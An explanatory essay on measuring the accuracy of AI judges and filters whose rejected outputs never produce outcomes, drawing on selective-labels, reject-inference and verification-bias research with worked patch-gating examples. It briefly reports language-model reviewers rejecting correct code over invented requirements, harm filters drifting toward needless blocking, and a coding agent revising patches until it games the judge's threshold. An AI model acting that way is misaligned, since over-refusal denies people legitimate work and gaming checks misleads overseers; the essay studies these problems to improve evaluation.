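# Validating AI judges when rejected outputs never produce outcomes

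## Why a judge's decisions hide the outcomes needed to check it

An AI judge is a model that evaluates the output of another AI system. Some judges only produce scores for people to read. Others decide what happens next, such as whether a software patch enters the codebase, whether a reply goes out to a customer, or which candidate answer a user sees. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on judges inside reasoning pipelines, treats a verdict with this power as a decision that the pipeline executes, and argues that the damage a judge can do depends on how much authority the pipeline gives it. A judge with 60% pairwise agreement is harmless if it only breaks ties among acceptable answers, but dangerous if it can overrule a correct consensus.

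A judge's authority to reject outputs also makes it hard to check. An output can succeed or fail only once someone uses it. Nobody uses the outputs the judge rejects, so nobody finds out whether those rejections were mistakes. Researchers call outcome records *selective labels* when they cover only the cases that an earlier decision accepted.

### The missing column

Suppose a judge screens 10,000 patches written by a coding agent and accepts 6,000 of them. The company merges those, and over the following weeks 5,700 work and 300 fail. The other 4,000 never run in production, so the company doesn't learn whether they would have worked.

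| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch works | 5,700 | ? | ? |
| Patch fails | 300 | ? | ? |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

For each patch, the judge computes a score, S, from what it can read, such as the code change and the bug description. The pipeline then makes a decision, D. It accepts the patch (D = 1) if S is at least a threshold, t, and rejects it (D = 0) otherwise. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patch works once merged and 0 if it fails. A rejected patch also has a Y, which is whether it would have worked had someone merged it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this assumes the outcome depends only on the decision applied to that case, not on who made it or on the decisions about other cases. This is an idealisation for patches, because two changes that each work alone can break the build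 together.

The company has counted 300 false accepts, which are bad patches that the judge let through, but it has no count of false rejects, which are good patches that the judge stopped. Precision, the share of accepted patches that work, is 5,700/6,000, or 95%. Recall, the share of working patches that the judge accepts, is 5,700/(5,700 + F), where F is the number of false rejects. F could be anywhere from 0 to 4,000, so the company can put bounds on recall but can't calculate it exactly. The next section works out those bounds.

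Real logs also lack outcomes for rejected cases. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The bank has no repayment data on the remaining 5,780.

Filling in the whole table requires patches whose quality has been established independently of the judge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework, and classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly by running stricter tests than the original benchmark used. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at three effort settings. Depending on the model and setting, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. The largest model, Opus, at its default effort, accepted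 26 wrong patches and rejected 2 correct ones. A team using that reviewer as a gate would eventually have discovered the 26 bad patches it had let through, but would never have learned that 2 of the rejected patches were correct. The exact rates deserve some caution because two of the three authors work for a company whose product gates code this way. Also, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may demand more than the bug report asked for, so some of the apparent false accepts may have been right.

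False rejects can look reasonable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) categorizes the reasons language models gave for rejecting correct code. Some models invented a requirement that was not in the specification, or assumed stricter input types. Others treated slow or untidy code as broken, or reported an off-by-one error where the boundary was right. A correctness label for each verdict makes these errors easy to identify. A deployed gate has no such labels, and the rejected code is never merged, so no outcome shows that the complaint was wrong.

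### Why the outcomes are missing

Whether the company can learn anything about the rejected patches from the accepted ones depends on what determined the decisions. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, explain the distinction for loan applicants, and it applies directly to patches. Let X be everything the company has recorded about a patch.

Outcomes are *missing at random* if, once X is known, the decision has no further connection with the outcome:

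P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X).

Accepted and rejected patches with the same records then work equally often, so the company can use the accepted ones to estimate how often the rejected ones would work. In the running example, this holds if the judge's verdict alone determines whether a patch is accepted and the company logs all of the judge's input. Two patches with identical records can then get different verdicts only because of random variation between the judge's runs, which is unrelated to whether the patches work.

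Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the decision and the outcome remain connected even after X is taken into account. Suppose an engineer hears that a database change is coming, pulls a batch of accepted patches that the change would break, and logs no reason. The pulled patches are worse than merged patches with the same values of X. Banasik and Crook give the equivalent example of a bank employee who overrides a credit score, and D'Amour writes of the unrecorded "intangibles" that human decision-makers use. The problem can also arise without a human. If the judge reads the code but the log keeps only the size and location of each patch, the judge's rejections depend on flaws that the log does not contain.

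A separate requirement is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance, so that its outcomes are sometimes seen. With a fixed threshold of 70, the company never merges a patch that scores 40, and more data on patches scoring 80 can't show directly how the rejected patch would have done. Run-to-run noise might let a few such patches through, but there may be very little noise. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it repeated its verdict on all 20.

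One common correction gives extra weight to accepted cases that were nearly rejected, so that they represent the rejected ones. Banasik and Crook point out that this fails if the lender followed its scoring rule exactly, even though the reason for every decision is then known, because every accepted case had an acceptance probability of one and none was nearly rejected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) likewise argues that standard corrections for selection bias often cannot deal with selective labels, even when the decision-maker used no unrecorded information. AI judges probably have this problem more often than loan officers do. Logging everything a model reads is easy, which makes the missing-at-random assumption easier to defend, but a fixed model with a fixed threshold decides so consistently that accepted and rejected cases no longer overlap.

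An example from cardiology shows how badly accepted cases can mislead. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram which emergency patients would have a stent or bypass. That outcome exists only for patients whom doctors chose to catheterise, and the doctors chose partly on symptoms and blood tests that the models were not given. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients it was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

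The comparison is imperfect because for untested patients the researchers had to use a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days. Still, they describe a mechanism that would produce such a reversal. Patients with normal-looking traces were tested only if something else was alarming, so a normal trace was associated with more disease among tested patients than among patients in general. There is little room for this effect when a gate decides alone, on logged inputs, but much more when engineers also pull patches for their own reasons.

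### Gates, best-of-several selection and harm screening

Meta runs a pass/fail gate roughly like the one in the patch example. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) describe language-model judges that help decide which agent-written code changes reach human reviewers. They tuned one judge to predict whether a change would eventually land or be abandoned, then had to check whether the previous judge's verdicts had caused some of the abandonments once the team could see them. They ruled this out for 36 of the 43 changes in their evaluation, because those changes were made before the verdicts were added to the workflow. A company whose judge has been in place from the start has no such earlier changes to evaluate it on.

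Teams often add a model judge to ordinary automated tests and require a patch to pass both. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that this arrangement cannot raise the number of false accepts and can only raise the number of false rejects. The paper rightly presents this as a safety property. But it also means that any errors the judge adds are false rejects, which deployment doesn't reveal because rejected patches never produce outcomes.

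Reward models, which score candidate outputs, are often used differently. The system generates several answers to one prompt and sends the user the one with the highest score. The judge applies no fixed threshold because it compares the candidates with each other, and a false reject is an answer that was better than the one sent. With four candidates per prompt, three quarters of all outputs never produce an outcome, however good the judge is.

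Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, could measure the loss from a judge's choices because all four candidate answers to each prompt had reference scores. The data set contained 5,000 prompts from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, which many teams would accept, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have achieved over picking at random. Most of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Reference scores are not deployment outcomes, but a deployed system would produce a result only for the chosen answer to each prompt, so its operators could not calculate the 21%.

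The third common use is screening for harm. A filter blocks replies that it scores as dangerous, so no one learns whether they would have hurt anyone. The closest well-studied parallel is bail, the leading example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a court learns whether a defendant will miss a court date only if it releases that defendant. Harm filters are probably harder to check than either bail or patches, because the outcomes recorded for accepted replies are unreliable too. Courts record missed appearances, but a developer may never learn of a harmful reply that the filter let through.

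### Agreement with raters is a different test

Developers usually validate a judge before deployment by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters on a benchmark. The raters label every item, including the ones the judge would reject, so no labels are missing. But the comparison only measures how well the judge agrees with the raters, and both can be wrong about whether an output will work when it is used.

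In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, two teams of engineers reviewed 56 agent-written patches, 36 of which had failed hidden tests. They saw each patch's title, summary and code change, and spent about five minutes per patch. One team identified 3 of the 36 failures as incorrect and the other identified 4. A judge that always agreed with either team would have had a perfect benchmark score but missed at least 32 of the failures. Engineers would presumably do better in ordinary reviews, because the sample leaned towards failures that a reader cannot see in the code. But those are also the failures for which a company most needs outcomes.

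Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same separation for whole product changes, such as a new prompt or a model swap, and asks whether a gain in judge scores predicts a gain with real users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, tested this on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. The judge's ratings of how clearly a headline informed the reader were precise, but after correction for noise they explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. A weak link is unsurprising because clarity and clicks are different goals, but it shows that a judge can rate clarity precisely without predicting clicks well. Even a link that a team has confirmed can weaken unnoticed after deployment, because the changes that the gate ships or rejects on judge scores alone no longer produce the measurements that would reveal the weakening.

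Agreement with raters also does not determine which threshold to use. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, notes that good agreement does not calibrate a judge's numeric score or a new cut-off, and that a gate's precision and recall need separate evidence.

### Verification bias, reject inference, selective labels

Researchers in medicine and lending encountered this problem decades before anyone used language models as judges. Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients with an abnormal screening result but not for the others, so a study that uses only the definitively tested patients misestimates the screening test's accuracy. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this *verification bias* in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008)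 illustrates the bias with 500 hypothetical patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer.

Among biopsied patients, 50 of the 55 with cancer had abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 91%. (Sensitivity corresponds to a judge's recall, with an abnormal scan in place of acceptance.) The correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each scan group and applies it to the whole group. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans gives 50, so sensitivity drops to 67/117, or 57%. This works only if the scan result alone influenced who had a biopsy, which is the missing-at-random assumption.

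Researchers overlooked the bias for a long time. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review found it, unrecognised by the authors, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists referral bias, ascertainment bias and work-up bias as other names for it.

Lenders encountered the same problem independently. They build credit-scoring models from the repayment records of people they accepted, then apply those models to all applicants. They use the term *reject inference* for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. David Hand and William Henley reviewed the methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) and concluded that the characteristics of rejected applicants don't help without additional assumptions.

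Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the name "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), along with contraction, a method that compares decision-makers of different strictness. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American consumer credit, calls reject inference analogous to the selective labels problem, and Schubert and colleagues trace that problem back to Begg and Greenes.

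These older fields usually had a little evidence about the rejected cases. Forty of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy anyway. The credit study could follow rejected applicants through their credit reports, which showed that more than 90% of all applicants had at least one other loan. A patch that the judge rejects has no similar record elsewhere, and in the running example none of the rejected patches received a follow-up check comparable to those forty biopsies.

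## What outcomes of accepted outputs can and cannot establish

The outcomes of the 6,000 merged patches answer some questions well. They put precision at 95%, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point either way. Because the company logs each patch's score, it can also see how the success rate changes above the threshold of 70. Suppose the outcomes break down like this:

| Score | Merged | Worked | Share that worked |
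|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 1,500 | 1,335 | 89.0% |
| 80–89 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95.0% |
| 90–100 | 2,500 | 2,465 | 98.6% |

The last column can be used to check calibration, which is how well the scores match actual success rates. If the company reads a score as the percentage chance that a patch works, this judge's scores in the seventies are too low. The judge also ranks merged patches better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71 among them when two patches in the same band count as a tie.

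The company can also calculate the effect of a stricter threshold. Raising it to 80 would increase precision to 97% but reject 1,335 working patches that the company now accepts. Recall would fall to 77% of its current value. The company can calculate this ratio without knowing recall itself, because both recall figures have the same unknown denominator, the total number of working patches, which cancels out.

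Outcomes of accepted outputs can establish the ratio of two judges' recalls even when they can't establish either recall, because both recalls have the same unknown denominator, which cancels. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, gives a hypothetical example of 82 patients who each have a CT scan and an MRI scan. The 21 patients with two normal scans have no biopsy, so neither scan's recall can be calculated. But CT detected 26 of the confirmed cancers and MRI detected 23, so CT's recall is 1.13 times MRI's. Two AI judges can be compared in the same way if the pipeline merges every patch that either judge approves, but not if it requires both approvals, because then it never merges the patches on which they disagree.

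A judge can perform well overall and still be weak in one category. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a judge on 485 benchmark items. It met their overall standard, but on items about following precise instructions it chose the correct answer only 58 times out of 154 under the stricter of two prompts. A company can look for similar weak spots by calculating precision separately for each type of merged patch.

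None of these figures describes what happens below the threshold. If the company calculates recall on merged patches alone, it gets 100%, because the judge rejected none of them. Lenders call evaluation on accepted cases alone the "known good-bad" approach. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that this approach can be highly misleading, particularly for measuring a model's fairness.

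### Worst-case bounds

The number of false rejects, F, could be anything from 0 to 4,000, so recall lies between 58.8% (5,700/9,700) and 100%. The judge was right about the 5,700 merged patches that worked and the 4,000 − F rejected patches that would have failed. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is therefore (9,700 − F)/10,000, which lies between 57% and 97%.

Economists call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who applied them to missing outcomes in 1989. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, retells Manski's example, a study of how many homeless people have a home six months later, when the researchers can find only some of them again. The derivation splits the overall success rate into two parts:

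P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) P(D = 1) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0) P(D = 0).

For the patches, this is 0.95 × 0.6 + q × 0.4, where q is the success rate that the rejected patches would have had. Every number except q is in the log. Setting q to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper bounds. Molinari proves that such bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data, so no analysis of the same log can narrow them without adding an assumption.

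The accuracy range is as wide as the share of outputs the judge rejects, which is 40 percentage points here. A judge with the same precision that rejected only 5% of patches would have a recall of at least 94.8%, without any assumptions. Worst-case bounds are therefore quite informative when a judge rejects few outputs, but much less so when it rejects many.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) developed a method for adding assumptions gradually. The analyst limits how far the outcome rate of rejected cases may differ from that of accepted cases with the same records. Setting the limit to zero assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and setting no limit gives the worst-case bounds. The researchers applied the method to personal loans at an Australian bank, where a credit score looked more accurate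 for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much unfunded applicants would have to differ from funded ones with the same records for this difference in accuracy to disappear.

That method needs accepted and rejected cases with the same records. The patch company has a fixed threshold, so it can only compare the two groups as wholes, but a cruder version of the exercise is still useful. If rejected patches would work at most half as often as merged ones, at most 1,900 of them are good and recall is at least 75%. The company can also work backwards from a target. Recall is at least 90% only if no more than 633 of the rejected patches, about 16%, would have worked. Engineers may have an opinion on whether that is plausible, but the outcomes of merged patches can't confirm it.

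### Two worlds with the same log

Consider two worlds in which the company has exactly the same log. They differ only in how the rejected patches would have done.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected patches that would work | 400 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 93.4% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 67% |

In world A the judge is doing well. In world B three quarters of its rejections are mistakes, and the company should lower the threshold or replace the judge. But the company can't tell which world it is in, because the scores, the code and the outcomes of merged patches are identical in both.

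Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of possible recall. If the company screened a million patches instead of 10,000, the sampling error in its precision estimate would shrink from about 0.5 to about 0.05 percentage points, but recall could still be anywhere from 58.8% to 100%. Molinari explains that, in general, larger samples reduce statistical error, but an identification problem remains until someone collects a different kind of data. Likewise, Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that as the labelled sample grows, a classifier's measured error approaches the rate among accepted cases, which generally differs from the rate among all cases.

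A better prediction model doesn't help either. If the company trained one on the merged patches, the training data would be the same in both worlds, so the model would make the same predictions about the rejected patches. Those predictions must be badly wrong in at least one world. To tell which world it is in, the company needs evidence about the rejected patches, which it could get by merging a random share of them.

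### Failed overlap and unrecorded factors

Exact answers are possible when outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, meaning that every kind of output has some chance of being accepted. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove this for the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to different groups in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. When an automated gate has complete logs, outcomes are usually missing at random, but there is usually no overlap.

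*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that a fixed threshold produces both results at once. Once S is known, D is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, including the outcome. Outcomes are therefore missing at random automatically. But the chance of acceptance is

P(D = 1 | S) = 1 if S ≥ t, and 0 if S < t,

so no merged patch has the same score as a rejected one and could stand in for it.

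Unlogged context causes a different problem. It is easier to miss than failed overlap, which is obvious in a plot of outcomes against scores because there are no outcomes below 70. No plot of the log can show a reason for rejection that nobody recorded. If the log keeps only each patch's size and location, the company will find merged and rejected patches of the same size in the same directory. Overlap will seem to hold, and standard corrections will produce an estimate. But the judge may have rejected one patch for a flaw that the log doesn't contain, in which case the merged patch is a poor guide to how the rejected one would have performed.

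Human overrides can cause the same problem. If engineers sometimes merge patches that the judge rejected, the company sees outcomes for some patches below the threshold, but only those that an engineer had some reason to trust.

| Set-up | Missing at random? | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, complete log | Yes | No |
| Fixed threshold, incomplete log | Probably not | Seems to hold |
| Engineers override without logging reasons | Probably not | Partial |
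| Random release with complete log | Yes | Yes |

A complete log needs to identify the judge as well as record the patch and the score. Usami and colleagues define a judge as a combination of model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving software, and treat a change to any of these as a new judge. If a team edits the rubric without recording the date, its log mixes the decisions of two judges.

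Judges also vary from run to run. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, studied 25 judges on 880 items, asking for each verdict twice in one wording and twice in another. The same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical prompts, and rewording lowered agreement further on all four tasks. Purely random variation is useful for validation because it occasionally lets through a patch that the judge would usually reject, for a reason unrelated to the patch's quality. The company can estimate how often the judge would accept such a patch by rerunning it on the logged input. But the variation mostly affects patches near the threshold, and some judges, such as Opus in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, vary very little.

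### Just below the threshold

A fixed threshold does let the patch company estimate how often patches scoring just below it would work, if the success rate changes smoothly with the score. Patches scoring 69 should then work about as often as patches scoring 70. Researchers rely on the same assumption in *regression discontinuity* studies, which compare outcomes for people on either side of a cut-off. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives the example of a scholarship for applicants whose test scores exceed a certain mark. The patch company has outcomes only for accepted patches, so it can't make such a comparison, but it can extend the trend in those outcomes a short way below the threshold.

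Suppose patches scoring 70 or 71 work 85% of the time, and 200 of the rejected patches scored 68 or 69. About 170 of those 200 would probably have worked, which may be a good reason to lower the threshold to 68. But this hardly narrows the possible range for recall, which runs from 58.9% to 97.1% because the company doesn't know how many of the other 3,800 rejected patches would have worked. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) stresses that results at a cut-off are local, so they can't be applied to other scores without further assumptions.

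One such assumption is that patches with lower scores never work more often than patches with higher scores. Rejected patches would then work at most 85% of the time, and recall would be at least 62.6%. This narrows the possible range of recall only slightly, and the assumption includes part of what the company wants to test, which is whether the judge ranks patches correctly below the threshold.

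Even the local inference can fail. The judge in Landesberg's main experiment used only about 20 distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, so the nearest rejected score may be several points below the threshold. Smoothness is also doubtful if the coding agent can see its score and revise a patch until it reaches 70. Some patches would then reach 70 because the agent had learned what raises the score, and they could be worse than patches at 69.

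### Best-of-n selection and inflated winning scores

When a system generates n answers and sends the one with the highest score, that score usually overstates the answer's quality. To calculate by how much, we can model each answer's true quality, Q, as a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the judge's score as S = Q + E, where E is an independent error with the same distribution.

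The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of 10 scores averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Half the variance in the scores comes from quality and half from error, so an answer's expected quality is half its score. The winner's quality therefore averages 1.09. The rest of its score is error, because answers with favourable errors are more likely to win. With 100 candidates, the winning score averages 3.55 and the winner's quality 1.77, so the winner is better on average, but its score overstates its quality by more.

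A company can detect this inflation because it sees how the chosen answers turn out, but it can't see how much better another answer would have been. In the model, a perfect judge would choose answers with an average quality of 1.54. The noisy judge's choices average 1.09, so it achieves 71% (1.09/1.54) of the possible gain over choosing at random. That share equals the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. Calculating the correlation requires outcomes for at least two answers to one prompt, and a deployed system gets only one outcome per prompt.

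A correlation between judge scores and outcomes across prompts does not show that the judge can pick the better answer to a given prompt. In a log that contains only the selected answers, easy prompts could have both high scores and good outcomes even if the judge chose among the answers at random. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

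Landesberg also compared five judges on about 500 prompts for which every candidate had a reference score. The simple model predicts the results surprisingly well:

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

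These are older models, and the strongest already did much better than the rest. But the candidates in that test came from different models or system prompts. Deployed systems more often draw several answers from one model, and those answers may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot that drew its answers this way, the judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, yet its choices achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The 2% is a rough estimate because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

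Tied scores were part of the problem in the main experiment. The judge gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the pairs it might have had to choose between. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison did not reliably help when there were four candidates.

Wang, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found a similar weakness in judges of research agents. They planted errors in the agents' reports and working records, then tested whether judges gave the original the highest score. Judges did so less often when there were four to seven flawed versions than when there was one. Some of that drop occurs simply because the original has to outscore more rivals, but the best output in a deployed best-of-n system also has to outscore all the others.

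### Missed harms and needless blocks

If a harm filter lets a harmful reply through, someone may notice the harm and report it. But no harm from the reply appears after a block, whether the reply was dangerous or harmless, so a needless block looks the same as a successful one. Liu and colleagues describe the equivalent problem with bail, where accuracy measured on released defendants may be overstated if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

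Suppose a filter screens 100,000 replies and blocks 2,000, and users report harm from 30 of the replies it lets through. If those reports are complete, 97,970 harmless replies went out. Recall, the share of harmless replies that the filter accepts, is then at least about 98%, because the filter blocks so little. But the share of blocked replies that were harmless could be anything from 0% to 100%. Recall could also be much lower on one subject than it is overall. If 3,000 of the replies concern drug doses and the filter blocks 1,200 of them, recall there could be as low as about 60%.

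This imbalance pushes developers towards stricter filters. Each reported harm is a reason to block more, and blocking more tends to reduce reports. Harmless replies that the filter blocks never appear in the outcome data, so a developer who adjusts the filter using only reported harms never gets evidence for loosening it.

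## Inferring the missing outcomes of rejected cases

The patch company could use the outcomes of merged patches to estimate how its 4,000 rejected patches would have done. Lenders have tried this for decades under the name reject inference, usually to train a better scorecard, the model that predicts whether an applicant will repay. They infer outcomes for rejected applicants and then train on all applicants. The patch company instead wants to measure a judge it already uses. In the largest study that could check its answers, reject inference improved measurement more than training, but the measurements depend heavily on where the inferred outcomes come from.

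### Labels from a rule or a model

The simplest method labels every rejected case bad, which assumes that the earlier decisions included no false rejects. That assumption alone would make the patch company's calculated recall 100%, the top of the worst-case range.

Hard-cutoff augmentation, also called extrapolation or reclassification, instead uses a model trained on accepted cases to predict each rejected case's chance of success. The analyst labels a rejected case good if its chance exceeds a cutoff and bad otherwise, then retrains the model on both groups. This assumes that the pattern among accepted cases also holds among rejected ones. A logistic regression fitted to the merged patches' success rates predicts a 50% chance of success at a score of about 54. If 1,500 of the rejected patches score above that, the company would count 1,500 false rejects and estimate recall at 79%. But the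 lowest-scoring merged patch is 16 points higher, so the company can't check whether the trend continues down to 54.

Retraining on such labels can also make the model worse. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) explains that it biases a logistic regression. A case with a 60% chance of success is labelled a certain success and one with a 40% chance a certain failure, so the retrained model's probabilities are too extreme. The paper also proves that using the probabilities themselves as fractional labels for the rejected cases returns exactly the original model. The model already fits these labels perfectly because they are its own predictions, and they add no information because those predictions came from the accepted cases.

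Parcelling sorts rejected cases into bands by predicted score, assumes a failure rate for each band, and labels that share of its cases as bad. Analysts usually assume a higher rate than among accepted cases with the same score. For patches scoring in the sixties, the trend among merged patches implies a failure rate of about 26%. Multiplying that rate by 1.15, a common choice at the lender that supplied data to Ehrhardt and colleagues, gives 30%, and multiplying it by 2 gives 52%. Parcelling can therefore handle outcomes that are missing not at random, but only if the analyst chooses the right multipliers, which can't be estimated or tested from the data.

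Reweighting leaves the rejected cases unlabelled and gives accepted cases extra weight to represent them. Crook and Banasik describe the usual procedure in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* The analyst sorts all cases into bands by their estimated chance of acceptance. In a band with A accepted and R rejected cases, each accepted case counts (A + R)/A times. This assumes that accepted and rejected cases in the same band succeed equally often. Without overlap, the bands that contain rejected cases have no accepted cases, so the patch company can't calculate weights for them.

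Self-learning repeats the labelling in rounds. A model trained on accepted cases labels only the rejected cases about which it is most confident, retrains with them included, and then labels more. It assumes that confident predictions are correct even for cases unlike any accepted one, and early mistakes feed into later rounds. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, designed a more cautious version:

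1. Discard the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones, since predictions about them are unreliable. The analyst can also discard those who most resemble accepted ones, since they add little.
2. Train a simple model, a logistic regression, on accepted applicants and use it to score a random sample of the remaining rejects.
3. Label only the most extreme scores, and add more bad cases than good ones, because rejected applicants probably default more often.
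4. Train a stronger model on the enlarged data.
5. Repeat until the estimated performance stops improving.

### Consistent rejection as a label

Experts sometimes reject every case of a certain type, so nobody sees an outcome for that type. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the experts' agreement as the missing label. The analyst trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, then labels as bad every case whose predicted chance of acceptance is below a small threshold. The method assumes that experts who agree about a type of case are probably right about it.

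The paper tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children and a limit of 5%. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate. The outcome, whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, exists only for investigated referrals. On the real data, the added labels made almost no difference to measured performance, probably because the model could predict few rejections that confidently. They helped much more in a partly artificial version of the data, but the researchers had set the outcomes in that version so that the confident rejections were correct. That experiment shows how much the method helps when its assumption holds, but it doesn't test whether real call workers were right.

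The method fails for an automated gate. A judge with a fixed threshold of 70 has zero probability of accepting a patch that scores lower, so every rejected patch falls under the 5% limit. The patch company would again label all rejects "bad" and get a recall of 100%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from several decision-makers. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed a way to infer agreement among experts when only one expert has seen each case. They check whether the model's prediction of a decision rests on the past decisions of many experts or of only one or two. A company with one judge has only one decision-maker, however many patches that judge has reviewed. Even many experts may agree because they share mistaken beliefs or biases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that observed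 data alone can't rule this out.

### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

Many studies test these methods on accepted applicants, or on rejected applicants whose outcomes the researchers inferred. Ehrhardt and colleagues call performance figures based on these inferred outcomes "deceptive".

John Banasik and Jonathan Crook, at the University of Edinburgh, had a much better sample. A British lender occasionally accepted almost everyone who applied for a credit product, to learn about the whole pool of applicants, and recorded the decision it would normally have made. The sample covers 12,208 people who applied in 1997. The researchers classed an account as bad if the lender transferred it for debt recovery within 12 months.

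The lender would normally have accepted about two thirds of these applicants. Crook and Banasik found that a model trained only on that group ranked all applicants almost as well as a model trained on everyone, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.784, so reject inference could add very little. In a later paper, they suggested this was because nearly 30% of the normally acceptable applicants turned out bad, which meant the first model's training data already included many failures. Only 5% of the patch company's merged patches fail, so a model trained on them has proportionally fewer failures to learn from.

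To study stricter lenders, the researchers built an artificial acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones. They could then pretend that a lender had accepted only the top fifth, the top two fifths and so on. These are the results for the strictest rule:

| Model trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | Top fifth | 0.865 | 89.3% |
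| Top fifth | All applicants | 0.782 | 70.2% |
| All applicants | All applicants | 0.805 | 73.7% |

A lender that tested its model on accepted applicants would have overstated the model's accuracy by 19 percentage points, an error that Crook and Banasik call "accept analysis delusion". The overstatement was 7 points for a lender that accepted the top three fifths of applicants, which is also the patch company's acceptance rate. The error could be quite different for patches, but the Edinburgh results are good reason to distrust any figure calculated on merged patches alone.

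The last row of the table shows that reject inference could have improved training by at most 3.5 points. Neither method they tested came close. Extrapolation left accuracy at 69.8%, and they describe it as "both useless and harmless". Reweighting made the ranking of applicants worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.737. An earlier study of the same sample, by Banasik, Crook and Lyn Thomas, modeled the selection step and found only a slight gain.

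Banasik and Crook traced the failure of reweighting to the accepted cases that received the largest weights. Under the strictest rule, the training data contained 1,289 accepted and 5,157 rejected applicants. Only 167 of the accepted applicants looked like probable rejects, and they had to represent all 5,157 rejected applicants. They were a poor substitute because 90% of them were good credit risks, compared with 61% of the rejected applicants. A company could make the same mistake if it reweighted patches that engineers merged by overriding the judge.

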